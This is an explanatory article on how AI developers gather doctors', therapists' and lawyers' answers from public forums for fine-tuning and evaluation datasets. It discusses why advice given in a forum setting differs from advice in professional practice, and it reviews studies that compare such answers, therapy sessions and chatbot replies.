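# Training AI on advice that professionals give on public forums

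## Where professionals answer strangers in public, and how AI developers use the answers

On some public question-and-answer sites, doctors, therapists and lawyers answer strangers' medical, psychological and legal questions. One of the best known is r/AskDocs, a section (or "subreddit") of the discussion site Reddit, where people post their symptoms and volunteer physicians reply. CounselChat is a similar site for therapy, and r/legaladvice is a similar subreddit for law. The replies stay online, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have gathered them into datasets. Some developers train models to write replies like these, while others use the replies as a standard for scoring what a model writes.

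A forum answer is a reply that a professional writes to a stranger on a public website, outside any professional relationship. Advice in practice is what a professional tells a patient or client they have taken on, when they can read records, ask questions and follow up. The setting changes the advice, so anyone who builds or judges a dataset needs to know which kind it holds. Developers often group HealthCareMagic and iCliniq with open forums, although these two sites sell consultations.

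| Site | Who may answer | Check on credentials | Named or paid | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounselChat (open) | Therapists | Site verifies them | Named; the reward is publicity | 2,129 question-and-answer pairs |
| r/AskDocs (open) | Anyone | Moderators check professionals who apply | Anonymous; rules bar payment | MedRedQA, 51,000 pairs |
| HealthCareMagic (consultation) | The site's doctors | Not documented with the dataset | Dataset omits names; patients usually pay | About 100,000 exchanges |
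| iCliniq (consultation) | The site's doctors | Not documented with the dataset | Dataset omits names; patients usually pay | About 10,000 exchanges |
| r/legaladvice (open) | Anyone | None | Mostly anonymous; unpaid | LegalQA, over 2,000 questions with newly written answers |
| Law Stack Exchange (open) | Anyone | None | Mostly pseudonymous; unpaid | 200 popular questions with their top answers |
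| Avvo (open) | Lawyers | Profiles tied to bar records | Named; the reward is publicity | None in wide use |

### The open forums

Anyone with a Reddit account may reply on r/AskDocs, and professionals can ask the moderators to verify them. Skepchick's blog post *Why ChatGPT Won't Replace Your Doctor Anytime Soon* (2023) describes the process. The applicant sends the moderators a photo of their credentials along with their Reddit username. The moderators then class the applicant as a physician, another professional with a doctorate, a holder of an advanced degree, or a medical student. A label next to the username, called flair, shows the category.

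A verified answerer is a forum member whose licence or training the site or its moderators say they have checked. On r/AskDocs, this can include students. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of research for clinicians, describes the physicians there as anonymous volunteers with verified credentials.

Dataset builders have to sort replies by flair and decide which flairs count, because otherwise the dataset would include many replies from laypeople. For *MedScore* (2025), a method of checking the facts in medical answers, the researchers compiled a list of 113 professional designations, such as "Physician" and "Physician - Cardiology". *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) incorrectly states that only verified professionals answer on r/AskDocs, and a reader who relied on this could easily skip the filtering.

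Laypeople write many of the forum's comments. *AskDoc* (Gupta, 2025) covers posts from January 2020 to May 2022 and reports that physicians wrote 29.8% of the 426,854 comments. An earlier count, covering 2013 to 2018, put their share at 12%. The physician comments in the newer data came from 1,641 people, who averaged about 77 each, so a model trained on them would imitate a fairly small group of volunteers. About half of the 177,850 posts got no reply from anyone but the poster. The forum's rules ask posters for their age, sex, height, weight, race, main complaint and its duration, existing conditions, medications and doses, and use of tobacco, alcohol and drugs. Many posters leave some of this out, and only 19% gave their race.

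In *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025) used an archive with known gaps to retrieve just over a million posts and 2.1 million comments from the forum's first nine years. Nguyen and colleagues released a much smaller selection, MedRedQA, in 2023. It pairs each of 51,000 questions from July 2013 to April 2022 with its most upvoted professional answer, and records the answerer's occupation and the score that readers gave the answer.

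*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) kept 33,090 of those pairs, about two thirds, after removing posts that referred to images, edited posts, and pairs in which either side had fewer than ten words. The paper also notes that the forum's moderators exclude pseudoscientific advice, payment for answers and AI-generated content. The rule against AI-generated content matters more for newer collections than for MedRedQA, which ends before ChatGPT was released.

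CounselChat lets only therapists answer. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as verified and named, with public profiles, while the people who ask stay anonymous. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, the therapists hold US licences, and the platform helps them build a reputation and meet potential clients. Nicolas Bertagnolli, who compiled the dataset, kept the therapists' names, links to their profiles and the number of upvotes for each answer. Developers can therefore look up who wrote each answer, which they cannot do with r/AskDocs. The dataset's drawback is its small size. *Curating a Large-Scale Motivational Interviewing Dataset using Peer Support Forums* (Welivita and Pu, 2022) counts 2,129 question-and-answer pairs on 31 topics, most often depression, relationships and intimacy.

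A therapist's label can also rest on the therapist's word alone. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) includes the rules of r/psychotherapy, a subreddit for practitioners, in an appendix. Under these rules, posters must be licensed and carry accurate flair. Impostors risk a permanent ban, but the rules mention proof only for users who appeal against a ban. In a downloaded file, this flair looks like flair from r/AskDocs, though only the r/AskDocs flair shows that someone checked the user's credentials.

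Answers from verified professionals are harder to find in law than in medicine or therapy. Anyone may answer on r/legaladvice, and the people who do are often not lawyers. Law Stack Exchange, part of a network of sites where readers vote answers up and down, requires no proof of expertise either.

Bhambhoria, Dahan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI for Law*, used both sites to test language models. They took only the questions from r/legaladvice and had law students write new answers, each with a link to a source. The students had trained in Canadian law, so they treated American questions as Canadian ones where they could and dropped the rest. New answers can also contain errors. In the paper's sample entry, a tenant asks about notice at the end of a lease, but the supporting link, judging by its address, leads to an article on pet custody in Ontario. For Law Stack Exchange, the researchers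 kept the existing answers and used the top-voted one as the "expert label", though a high vote count means only that readers liked an answer, not that a lawyer wrote it.

Avvo, an American directory of lawyers with a public question section, is more like CounselChat than like the other two legal sites, because the lawyers who answer use their own names and hope to attract clients. It would be an obvious source of legal answers by identifiable professionals, but no dataset made from it has become standard.

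### The consultation sites

On HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, a patient consults a doctor, usually for a fee, and the site later shows some of the exchanges to the public. Similar arrangements existed by 2009, when the survey *Emerging Patient-Driven Health Care Models* reported that MedHelp charged $22 for a question to a physician and nothing for a question to its communities, where peers or professionals might respond. Such sites usually displayed questions and replies publicly unless the patient marked them as private. Paid consultations therefore ended up on the open web beside free advice, and someone collecting pages in bulk could easily miss the difference.

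The sites also do not always reveal the terms on which their doctors work. *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*, from 2013, compared four of them. WebMD and the Israeli site BeOK relied on named volunteers and a few paid guest experts. AskTheDoctor and NetDoctor did not name their doctors or explain how they rewarded them.

The datasets from HealthCareMagic and iCliniq leave the same gap. In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered about 100,000 exchanges from HealthCareMagic and about 10,000 from iCliniq. They automatically filtered out very short HealthCareMagic exchanges, removed faulty responses by hand, corrected the grammar with software and deleted anything that identified the doctor or patient. In describing the data, they do not say how either site vets its doctors or what it pays them, and because they removed the names, users of the dataset cannot find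 out who wrote a given reply. HealthCareMagic is still very attractive because it offers nearly fifty times as many exchanges as CounselChat.

By the definitions above, a reply to a paying patient is not quite a forum answer. The doctor has accepted a customer, but usually lacks the records and continuing care that go with advice in practice. A dataset that merges these exchanges with r/AskDocs replies should at least have a column recording the source of each one.

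### Why developers use public answers

Developers would mostly prefer records of real consultations. Welivita and Pu call the responses of real counsellors the ideal material for training therapeutic chatbots, but they did not use them because the holders of existing collections, including one of about 22,000 responses, keep them closed for ethical reasons. Medical records fall under privacy law, and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality.

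Privacy rules can restrict how researchers process clinical data, even when they already hold it. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) used openly downloadable models to generate artificial therapy conversations from patient questionnaires, because privacy rules prohibited sending the questionnaires to an outside company's model.

Little therapy dialogue is publicly available. Wu et al. presented AnnoMI as the first freely accessible set of professionally transcribed therapy dialogues with expert annotation. Its 133 conversations demonstrate good and bad technique in one method, motivational interviewing.

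A later search suggests that the supply has not grown much. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) looked for every public counselling dataset that paired authentic or clinically grounded messages with responses from therapists or clinicians. As of May 2025, they found three. MentalChat16K includes transcripts from a clinical trial. EmoCare derives from 260 counselling sessions, which ChatGPT had reworded into a standard form. The third, CounselChat, comes from a public forum.

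Web text is plentiful, but it rarely shows who wrote it or what they were qualified to say. Bertagnolli says he compiled CounselChat because most open mental health data came from forums like Reddit and did not capture the language that counsellors use. Forum answers by verified professionals are among the few texts that are both public and written by someone with training. Other researchers can download the same answers to repeat or criticise a study.

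### Training on the answers and testing against them

The most common way to train on forum answers is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing language model on chosen examples so that it imitates them. Li and colleagues made ChatDoctor by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on the HealthCareMagic exchanges. During fine-tuning, the model receives the patient's message and predicts the doctor's reply piece by piece. The software adjusts the model wherever its prediction differs from what the doctor wrote, without checking whether the doctor was right.

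Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. A model trained on these pairs learns to give answers more like the better ones. Two CounselChat replies to the same question, one with twelve upvotes and one with none, would form such a pair if the developer trusts upvotes as a sign of quality.

Testers may treat a forum answer as correct and score a model's answer against it. In the ChatDoctor study, the iCliniq doctors' replies served as the "ground truth", and software measured how closely each model's answers matched them in meaning.

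A forum answer may also serve as a human baseline, which means that the same raters score it and the model's answer so the two can be compared. For *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues had 100 mental health professionals rate top-voted CounselChat answers and answers from three language models, without telling them the source of any answer. Baselines and answer keys are easy to confuse because both are called "gold references". A model can outscore a baseline, whereas any departure from an answer key counts against it. Badawi and colleagues keep the distinction, calling their human responses a baseline reference, not absolute ground truth.

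An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers in place of a human rater. Bhambhoria and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge to compare each model's answer with the reference. It chose one of five verdicts: the answer contained less than the reference, contained more, contained the same details, disagreed with it, or approached the question too differently to be compared.

### One answer in both roles

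In an invented example, a 29-year-old woman writes on r/AskDocs: "I've taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks for a sore knee and now my stomach burns. Can I take omeprazole with it?" An account with physician flair replies: "You can, but the ibuprofen is the likely cause. Stop it and use acetaminophen for the knee. If your stools turn black, go to the ER."

For fine-tuning, a developer uses the woman's post as the input and the physician's reply as the target. After training on thousands of similar pairs, the model will tend to answer as this physician did, in a few short sentences, starting with a verdict and asking no questions.

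When developers use the same reply as an answer key, they keep it out of the training data and give the finished model only the post. Suppose the model gives the same advice as the reply but also asks about alcohol, kidney disease and other medicines. An LLM judge might classify the model's answer as containing everything in the reply and more, or as not comparable to it, and the model's score would depend on that classification. If developers used the reply as a human baseline instead, clinicians would rate both answers and could prefer either.

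The same question and reply cannot be used both to train and to test a model, because the model might reproduce the physician's reply it had trained on. MedRedQA therefore has a separate test set, with 5,099 questions in the version that *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* used. ChatDoctor was trained on data from one site, HealthCareMagic, and tested on data from another, iCliniq.

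## Why the setting changes what a professional says

A cardiologist who answers a stranger on r/AskDocs has the same medical knowledge as she does in her clinic, but she knows less about the person, has no responsibility for what happens next, and her answer is public. Therapists and lawyers are in much the same position. Some of these conditions make the advice more cautious than it would be in professional practice and others make it bolder, so a developer cannot assume that forum answers all err in the same direction.

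### Missing information and a single exchange

A doctor on a forum such as r/AskDocs cannot examine the person or open their records, and usually has only the post to work from. In 2003 the ethics council of the American Medical Association (AMA), the main association of US physicians, warned that advising strangers online in this way raises the risk of misdiagnosis and unsuitable treatment. The warning appears in a background report to the AMA's *Ethical Practice in Telemedicine* (2022). The council also described an online second-opinion service at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The service collected patients' records and test results, but the clinic still attached a notice that its doctors might lack important information because they had not met the patient.

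A doctor answering on a public forum can't examine the person asking. The doctor can list several possible causes and recommend an in-person exam, which makes the answer more cautious than it would be in an office visit. Or the doctor can assume the case is typical and answer confidently, which works well unless the case is unusual.

The gap between what a professional can say on a forum and in a clinic depends on the question. The AMA council wrote in 2016 that how doctors get their information matters less than whether they have what they need. A doctor on a forum can explain a cholesterol result nearly as well as one in a clinic, but cannot press on an abdomen to check whether it is tender. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported a similar pattern for telemedicine sites, which diagnosed correctly more often when the patient supplied a photo and less often when the diagnosis depended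 on seeking more information.

On a public forum, therapists cannot hear a person's tone of voice or see their facial expression, and lawyers cannot read the documents. A tenant who summarises a lease may leave out the clause that decides the dispute, and the lawyer has no way of knowing that it exists.

In their own practice, professionals ask questions before they advise, but on a forum they can usually write only one reply. Li and colleagues point out in *CounselBench* that services such as CounselChat run mainly on single exchanges with little follow-up. A therapist who would normally spend most of a first session listening has to offer something useful straight away, so the advice is general enough to suit almost anyone with a similar problem. Doctors and lawyers can write conditional answers ("if the swelling is only on one side, go in today"), but then the reader has to work out which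 condition applies. They can also reply with only a question, but that doesn't help if the poster never comes back.

### Responsibility, audience and motive

A family doctor can suggest waiting a week because she will see the patient again. A doctor answering questions on a forum won't see the patient, so she has reason to recommend seeking care sooner or to list warning signs to watch for.

The lack of responsibility can also make professionals less cautious. In the United States, a malpractice claim usually depends on a professional relationship, so a volunteer who avoids forming one risks little by giving an opinion. Some will say things on a forum that they would hold back in an office. They may also answer carelessly, or outside their speciality, because no patient will return to complain.

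Forum answers have readers other than the person who asked. A dose that is safe for the poster might harm a later reader with kidney disease, so a careful doctor may leave it out. People who answer under their own names also have reputations to protect, which gives them good reason to stay close to conventional opinion. The AMA's *Ethical Physician Conduct in the Media* (2022) reminds physicians that their public conduct can also affect colleagues and the institutions they belong to. Upvotes can encourage less caution if readers prefer a short, confident reply to a careful one.

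Volunteers fit their answers around paid work, so they tend to write short replies to questions they can settle quickly. On CounselChat and Avvo, answers also advertise the professionals who write them. Legal News' *ABA issues ethics opinion on website marketing* quotes the American Bar Association (ABA), the national association of US lawyers, calling a lawyer's website "a 24-hour marketing tool", and a public answer can also market its writer at any hour. This gives professionals a reason to sound warm and polished, and to conclude that the reader needs a lawyer or a therapist. That conclusion may be true, but it can also serve the writer's interest.

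Lawyers have one more difficulty, because laws differ between states. If a poster does not say where they live, the lawyer can describe the usual rule and warn that it varies, or guess the state and risk confidently stating the wrong law. Location matters less in medicine, where a broken wrist needs much the same treatment in Ohio as in Texas.

### Who asks and who answers

People who post on forums differ from people in waiting rooms. The AMA council noted in 2003 that patients were going online to get around distance and other practical obstacles. It cited a survey in which 41% of patients were reluctant to visit a doctor's office for questions they could settle by other means, such as email. In mental health, Li and colleagues describe users who have no access to full-length therapy or do not feel ready for it.

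Privacy also attracts people to forums. The AMA council's 2016 report mentions research suggesting that patients may feel less intimidated, and speak more candidly, when they communicate electronically. Forums therefore probably receive a larger share of questions about sex, drugs, debt and domestic violence than clinics do, along with minor questions that nobody would pay to ask. Some groups are likely to be scarce on forums. The council named some elderly people, people whose impairments make the technology hard to use, and communities that use the internet less.

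Who posts on a forum can change the right answer. If someone has already seen two doctors, a reply may skip the basic advice they have heard, but that reply would be incomplete for a typical patient with the same symptoms. "See a doctor" is also less useful to someone who posted because they couldn't afford one.

Professionals on a public forum choose which questions to answer, which a doctor with a full appointment list cannot do. On r/AskDocs they leave many posts unanswered. If volunteers prefer questions that are clear, interesting or quick, the answered posts will underrepresent the messier cases that doctors see in practice. Professionals also choose whether to take part. Some like giving advice in public, some want clients, and some feel they owe the public free work. Clinicians who think it irresponsible to advise strangers online will not appear in the dataset, so the more cautious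 members of the profession are probably missing.

### What the professional bodies allow

The American Medical Association's ethics council set out a scale of responsibility for doctors online. Doctors who write general articles for a health site are like the author of a book, and do not have to answer for what a particular reader does. Doctors who reply to one person's question have more responsibility. The council compared this to a "cocktail party consult", in which someone asks a doctor for guidance at a social event. Specialists who review scans from a distance have still more, and doctors who treat patients by video have the full responsibility of a treating physician. Replies on r/AskDocs are closest to the cocktail party consult, although the council's example was a doctor affiliated with the health site.

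The AMA asks doctors who answer individual questions through a telehealth service to explain the service's limits, tell people how to arrange follow-up care, and encourage them to tell their regular doctor about the consultation. A doctor who carries these habits over to a forum will write lines such as "I can't diagnose this online" and "bring it up with your own doctor".

A disclaimer that no doctor-patient relationship exists may help a doctor in a legal dispute, but the AMA council held that it does not remove the doctor's ethical responsibility. The council also expects anyone who answers a personal health question to have suitable clinical experience and a way to get the crucial information. On a forum, the doctor can only ask for that information, and the person may not reply. Without it, the doctor can still follow the rule by keeping the answer general or referring the person elsewhere.

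The rules used to be stricter. In December 2002 a group of medical societies and liability insurers concluded that doctors should consult online only with existing patients. By 2016 the AMA accepted answers to strangers on the conditions above, though it still advises doctors not to use email to establish a relationship with a patient. According to a copy of the AMA text, its separate guidelines on email and texts explicitly exclude online discussion groups and public support forums. A volunteer on r/AskDocs therefore has to reason from rules written for other settings.

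Under *Standard 9* (2014) of the American Psychological Association (APA), psychologists give opinions on a person's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If reasonable efforts to examine the person fail, they document those efforts and explain the limits of their opinion. Psychologists who give public advice online must also keep to what their training and the literature support, and must not imply a professional relationship with the recipient. A psychologist can therefore explain panic attacks and their treatment on a forum, but should not tell a poster that she has panic disorder. Counsellors and social workers, who also answer such questions, follow their own associations' codes.

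The APA is revising its ethics code. The December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would make psychologists responsible for keeping professional social media content attributable to them accurate and up to date. Another clause, which concerns people who build datasets, would bar psychologists from using archived public posts in sensitive research if the writers had not consented and could not reasonably have foreseen such use. The APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, listed the revision as still in progress.

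Lawyers risk acquiring obligations by accident. The ABA publishes model rules, which states adopt with their own changes. Under Model Rule 1.18, anyone who talks to a lawyer about possibly hiring them is a "prospective client", even if the lawyer never takes the case. The lawyer owes that person confidentiality. If the lawyer has learned something that could seriously harm the person, the lawyer may also have to turn away the other side in the same dispute or a closely related one. The ABA Journal's *Websites May Trigger Unforeseen Ethics Obligations to Prospective Clients* describes how online contact can create these duties. A lawyer who hears too much from a stranger could lose a paying client, so they have a reason to discourage the details that would make their advice accurate.

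The ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to websites in August 2010, in Formal Opinion 10-457. It warned lawyers about discussing specific facts online in ways that might leave the other person unsure whether they are a client, according to the ABA Journal's *Beware of Fact-Specific E-Mail Discussion, Says ABA Ethics Opinion*. A disclaimer is generally necessary as well. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in its digest that the committee acknowledged legal information and legal advice are hard to distinguish. According to the software vendor Ezel's summary of the working test, an answer looks like advice if it addresses the reader's own circumstances, but generally not if it addresses a hypothetical case. A lawyer can reduce the risk by writing "a landlord" where the poster wrote "my landlord", but the reader then has to work out whether the general statement applies to them.

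The New York State Bar Association compares answering questions online to writing for publication, which lawyers may do as long as they do not undertake to give individual advice. They also must not solicit clients there. The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 12-03* dealt with a paid site whose terms limited its legal experts to general information and barred them from proposing "a specific course of action". The D.C. Bar visited a number of legal chat rooms, and all of them offered "legal information" and disclaimed "legal advice".

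State licensing adds to the caution. The ABA's Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers to practise in a state where its rules don't allow them to. An Ohio lawyer who tells a Texas tenant how to handle her dispute may be breaking Texas's rules. It is safer to describe how such disputes usually go and suggest a Texas lawyer.

Bodies that discipline professionals can act only against people they can identify, so the named professionals on CounselChat and Avvo probably word their answers more cautiously than an anonymous physician on r/AskDocs. Bar ethics rules do not bind the laypeople who answer on r/legaladvice, although laws against practicing without a license may.

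### The same question on a forum and in an office

The three examples below are constructed.

A 41-year-old woman writes on r/AskDocs that her left calf has been sore and slightly swollen since a long flight two days ago. She takes a combined contraceptive pill and asks whether she can wait until next week. A physician replies: "Probably a strain, but with a flight and the pill I can't rule out a clot from here. Get an ultrasound today. If you get chest pain or trouble breathing, call 911."

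When the woman sees her own doctor, the doctor measures both calves and finds almost no difference. The doctor asks how the pain started, and the woman remembers feeling something pull as she sprinted for a connecting flight. The risk of a clot looks low, and a normal result on a D-dimer, a blood test for signs of clotting, makes one very unlikely. The doctor recommends rest and books a follow-up for Friday. She also notices migraines with aura in the woman's records. These raise the risk of stroke on a combined pill, so they discuss other contraceptives.

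The forum physician recommended a scan because he could not measure the woman's leg or order a blood test. He could reply only once, so he did not ask how the pain began. He warned her about chest pain in place of the Friday appointment. He did not know about her migraines because he had no records and she had no reason to mention them in a post about her calf. His advice was right for what he knew, but a doctor who had examined her would not have given it.

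A woman writes on CounselChat that her husband checks her phone every night and gets angry when she sees friends, and she asks whether she should leave him. A therapist replies, "I'm sorry you're living with this. Monitoring can be part of a pattern of control, and it makes sense that you feel uneasy. A local therapist could help you work out what you want. If you ever feel unsafe, a domestic violence hotline can help at any hour."

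In an office, the therapist sees the woman alone and asks whether her husband has ever hurt her. She says he put his hands round her throat last winter, a warning sign of deadlier violence later. Because leaving can be the most dangerous time, they work out where she could go and how she could prepare without her husband noticing, but the therapist does not tell her whether to leave. They arrange to meet again in four days.

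The forum therapist had a single exchange and used it to answer rather than ask questions, so she did not learn about the attack. She avoided describing the husband's character because she had never met him, and the APA's standard on assessment discourages such judgements. She offered the hotline and the referral because she could not follow up herself. She had good reason to omit a detailed plan for leaving, because the page was public and the husband reads his wife's phone.

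A tenant writes on a legal forum that he moved out five weeks ago and his landlord has kept his whole $1,400 deposit "for painting". He does not name his state. A lawyer replies: "Most states give landlords a deadline to return a deposit or list deductions, and landlords usually can't charge for ordinary wear. Look up your state's deadline, send a written demand and consider small claims court. This is general information and doesn't make you my client."

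A lawyer in California, where the tenant lives, knows that the deadline there is 21 days. She reads his papers and finds that on day 18 the landlord sent an itemised list, which the tenant had mistaken for a receipt, so arguing that the landlord missed the deadline would fail. The lease required permission to redecorate, and the tenant had painted one bedroom black without asking. She advises him to accept the cost of repainting that room, demand the remaining $900, and go to small claims court if the landlord refuses.

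The forum lawyer left out the deadline because he did not know the state. He could not see the list or the lease, and the ABA's guidance gave him a reason to talk about landlords in general and add the last sentence. Both lawyers recommended a written demand and then small claims court. The forum answer left the tenant expecting too much money, but it was free, while an office consultation might have cost a good part of the $900.

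### Where the setting improves the advice

A lawyer with no stake in a case has little reason to exaggerate its strength. One chat service that the D.C. Bar visited promised users "a completely candid evaluation", explaining that the lawyer would not represent them afterwards or get a share of any fee. A volunteer on r/AskDocs can likewise tell a poster that an expensive test is pointless, or that drinking is probably causing their symptoms. A family doctor might bring up the drinking more gently to keep the patient coming back. Professionals are less free to be candid on sites where their answers bring in clients.

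Some posters would otherwise get no professional advice. The AMA council judged that remote care can be appropriate even when it is less than ideal, if the alternative is no care. Its example was a person who lives six hours' drive from a specialist, for whom telemedicine may be the better choice even if an in-person visit would be slightly better. A forum answer offers much less than telemedicine, but it can still help a frightened person learn that a symptom needs attention today. Writing also gives the professional time to look up a drug interaction or a statute, and the poster can read the answer again later.

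In an office, usually only the patient hears a physician's advice, but on r/AskDocs, another physician can object to a mistaken reply, and the first can amend or withdraw it. A reader of the whole thread sees the disagreement, but a developer using MedRedQA does not, because the dataset keeps one answer per question.

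## What comparisons with practice have measured

Researchers have measured parts of the difference between forum answers and advice in practice, but usually without comparing the two directly. They have compared professionals on Reddit with laypeople on Reddit, good therapy sessions with poor ones, and doctors' messages to their own patients with chatbot drafts. Anyone who combines these results has to allow for the fact that forums and clinics differ in who asks, who answers, and the conditions for giving advice.

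### Professionals and peers on Reddit

In *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums*, Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues collected 9,685 comments by 283 people whose flair on r/psychotherapy described them as mental health professionals. They compared these with 92,698 comments by other users, whom they called peers. All the comments were direct replies to the original poster, in threads from 2009 to 2020 on 77 subreddits about mental health and support.

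The researchers first tested whether software could tell the professionals' comments from the peers' by their wording. They cut the peer comments down to the same number as the professional ones, so that guessing would be right half the time. A simple classifier that counted individual words was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% when it used only 73 broad categories of words, such as pronouns or words about the future. The professionals' wording therefore differed from the peers', but the two overlapped substantially.

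Peers swore more than professionals, used more internet slang, and wrote more about the past and about themselves, perhaps because they were describing their own similar experiences. Professionals used "you" and "they" more and wrote more about the future. An earlier study of crisis counselling by text message found that clients were more likely to feel better afterwards if their language shifted from themselves and the past towards other people and the future. Clients were more likely to make this shift if the counsellor made it first.

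Comments that drew a reply from the poster tended to resemble the professionals' general style, whether professionals or peers wrote them. The association was weak, with rank correlations of 0.16 for professionals' comments and 0.19 for peers', and a reply does not prove that the comment helped.

The results for style matching are harder to interpret. This measure compares how often a post and its reply use small words such as pronouns and prepositions. Professionals matched the poster more closely than peers did in communities about mood and compulsive disorders, but less closely in communities about broad social issues. One earlier study found closer matching in good face-to-face counselling, but another found looser matching in good counselling by text message, so whether close matching is a sign of good counselling may depend on the medium.

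Professionals seem to bring some counselling habits to Reddit. In one example, a poster who had been in hospital with paranoid thoughts asked for tips. A licensed counsellor suggested setting aside what the thoughts were about and noticing the fear in them, then asked what might help the poster feel safer in those moments. The poster said they would try it.

Lahnala and colleagues state that their analysis does not show that professionals' comments help people more. It also cannot show how far the professionals departed from their usual practice, because the researchers had no sessions to compare the comments with. Some of the "peers" may have been professionals without flair, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

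### Advice in therapy sessions

Evidence about practice comes from studies of what therapists do in sessions. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) first measured how good human sessions differ from poor ones, to set a standard for judging chatbots. It used 259 conversations, already labelled as high or low quality, in motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. A GPT-based classifier sorted the therapists' statements into 13 kinds of behaviour.

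Problem solving was 9.2 percentage points less common in the good sessions than in the poor ones. Psychoeducation (teaching clients about psychology or their condition) was 4.6 points less common, and telling clients that their reactions were normal was 5.4 points less common. Therapists in the good sessions more often asked about clients' experiences (by 9.9 points) and put clients' emotions into words (by 8.3 points). They also reflected on clients' needs nearly nine turns earlier than therapists in the poor sessions.

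A therapist on CounselChat usually replies only once, so they cannot spend nine turns listening before giving advice. An answer that reassures the poster, explains anxiety and suggests three things to try can still be a reasonable forum answer, even though it consists largely of behaviours that were more common in the poor sessions. But developers should not treat a collection of such answers as a sample of good therapy.

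The figures are approximate because the classifier, though useful, made many mistakes. It scored 57.7% on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, averaged over the 13 behaviours, while random labels scored 14.1%. The sessions may not be typical either. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which drew on the same collection, describes its source as public videos on YouTube and Vimeo, and therapists may behave differently on camera. The labels record how well a session followed motivational interviewing, not whether the client improved. Motivational interviewing also discourages unrequested advice more than some other methods do.

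Hill, Knox and Duan (2023) covered more kinds of therapy in their review, *Advice, Suggestions, Recommendations*, and found more favorable results for advice. The review combined seven studies with 327 clients and 131 therapists. Therapists gave advice in many sessions and in most approaches. The immediate effects were neutral, measured by how clients engaged during the session and how helpful they found the advice when they watched a recording afterwards. Later effects were positive, and included clients acting on the recommendations by subsequent sessions. Hill and colleagues caution that differences between the studies' methods may explain part of this pattern.

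The effects also depended on the relationship between therapist and client and on the client's collaboration before the advice came, both of which a forum mostly lacks. The content and difficulty of the advice mattered too, and a forum therapist can control those. Even so, the positive results don't automatically apply to CounselChat, where there is usually no next session.

The review defines advice fairly narrowly. According to an article by Hill in Psychotherapy Bulletin, it excludes homework and guidance on how to use the session itself. Forum therapists often suggest exercises such as keeping a diary, which might count as homework in a clinic, so anyone comparing forum advice with advice given in therapy would need to use the same definition for both.

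It also matters whether the client asked for advice. In *Solicited and Unsolicited Therapist Advice in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, Prass, Ewell and colleagues (2020) separated advice that clients had asked for from advice they had not, in therapy that 30 doctoral students gave to 98 clients. Most people who post on CounselChat have asked for advice, so the answers they get are more fairly compared with sessions in which the client also asked for it. Comparing those answers with therapy in general would make forum therapists look more directive than they are.

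*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a forum by having therapists write their replies. Seventeen licensed therapists read messages from a fictional client one at a time and typed a reply to each as if texting a real person. There were two scenarios, each with five or six messages. The first was about a relationship and the couple's parents, and the second was about depression and social anxiety that led to thoughts of suicide.

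On average, the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times, made 3.0 suggestions, explained psychological ideas 2.4 times and offered reassurance only 0.2 times. The chatbots in the study asked for detail 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. The therapists asked about twice as many questions as they made suggestions even though their questions could not bring out anything new, because the client's next message stayed the same whatever the therapist wrote.

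This suggests that writing alone does not stop therapists from asking questions. They may ask fewer on forums because they do not expect a reply. Scholich's study cannot confirm this, since none of its therapists wrote a one-off public reply to the same client.

### Single replies and whole sessions

Several studies have found that raters prefer a chatbot's single reply to a human counsellor's. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this holds for a whole session. It used 27 text conversations that users had agreed to make public. They came from Cheeseburger Therapy, a site where volunteers with 25 to 40 hours of training offer single sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).

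The researchers produced a second version of each session by giving GPT-4 the clients' messages and instructions based on the volunteers' training manual. Three licensed clinical psychologists then assessed both versions without knowing which was which. Based on the psychologists' comments and the observations of seven peer counsellors, the researchers judged the human sessions moderately effective but uneven, and the GPT-4 sessions less effective overall. GPT-4 kept to the method more closely, but it lectured and imposed solutions.

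A short reply can be more useful in a session than it seems on its own. In one exchange, a client mentioned that their training would take three years longer than expected. The volunteer answered, "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explained that this was on top of the four years they had already planned for. A rater who saw only the volunteer's message would probably score it low for helpfulness, although it brought out an important fact. GPT-4 did not follow up on the client's remark, so the researchers left the explanation out of the GPT-4 version of the conversation.

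The reversal is less certain than it sounds, partly because the results for single replies come from earlier studies with other questions and raters. Nobody ranked the same material both ways. The clients had also written their messages in response to a human, which probably favored the human side. Iftikhar and colleagues chose not to report the psychologists' numerical scores, because the study's method could not capture how a client would have reacted to GPT-4.

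The human counsellors were volunteers, so the study provides little evidence about how licensed therapists behave in sessions. It does support separating forum answers from session transcripts in a dataset, because a forum answer has to make sense on its own, while a good turn in a session may be three words long. Session transcripts can also contain bad practice. One volunteer treated self-harm as a common response to stress, which a psychologist called inappropriate.

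### Doctors' messages to their own patients

Many clinics have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can see test results and send questions to their doctor's office. Portal replies are the closest thing in medical practice to forum answers, because both are written answers to written questions. The main difference is that on a portal the doctor can open the patient's records, order tests and expect to hear from the patient again.

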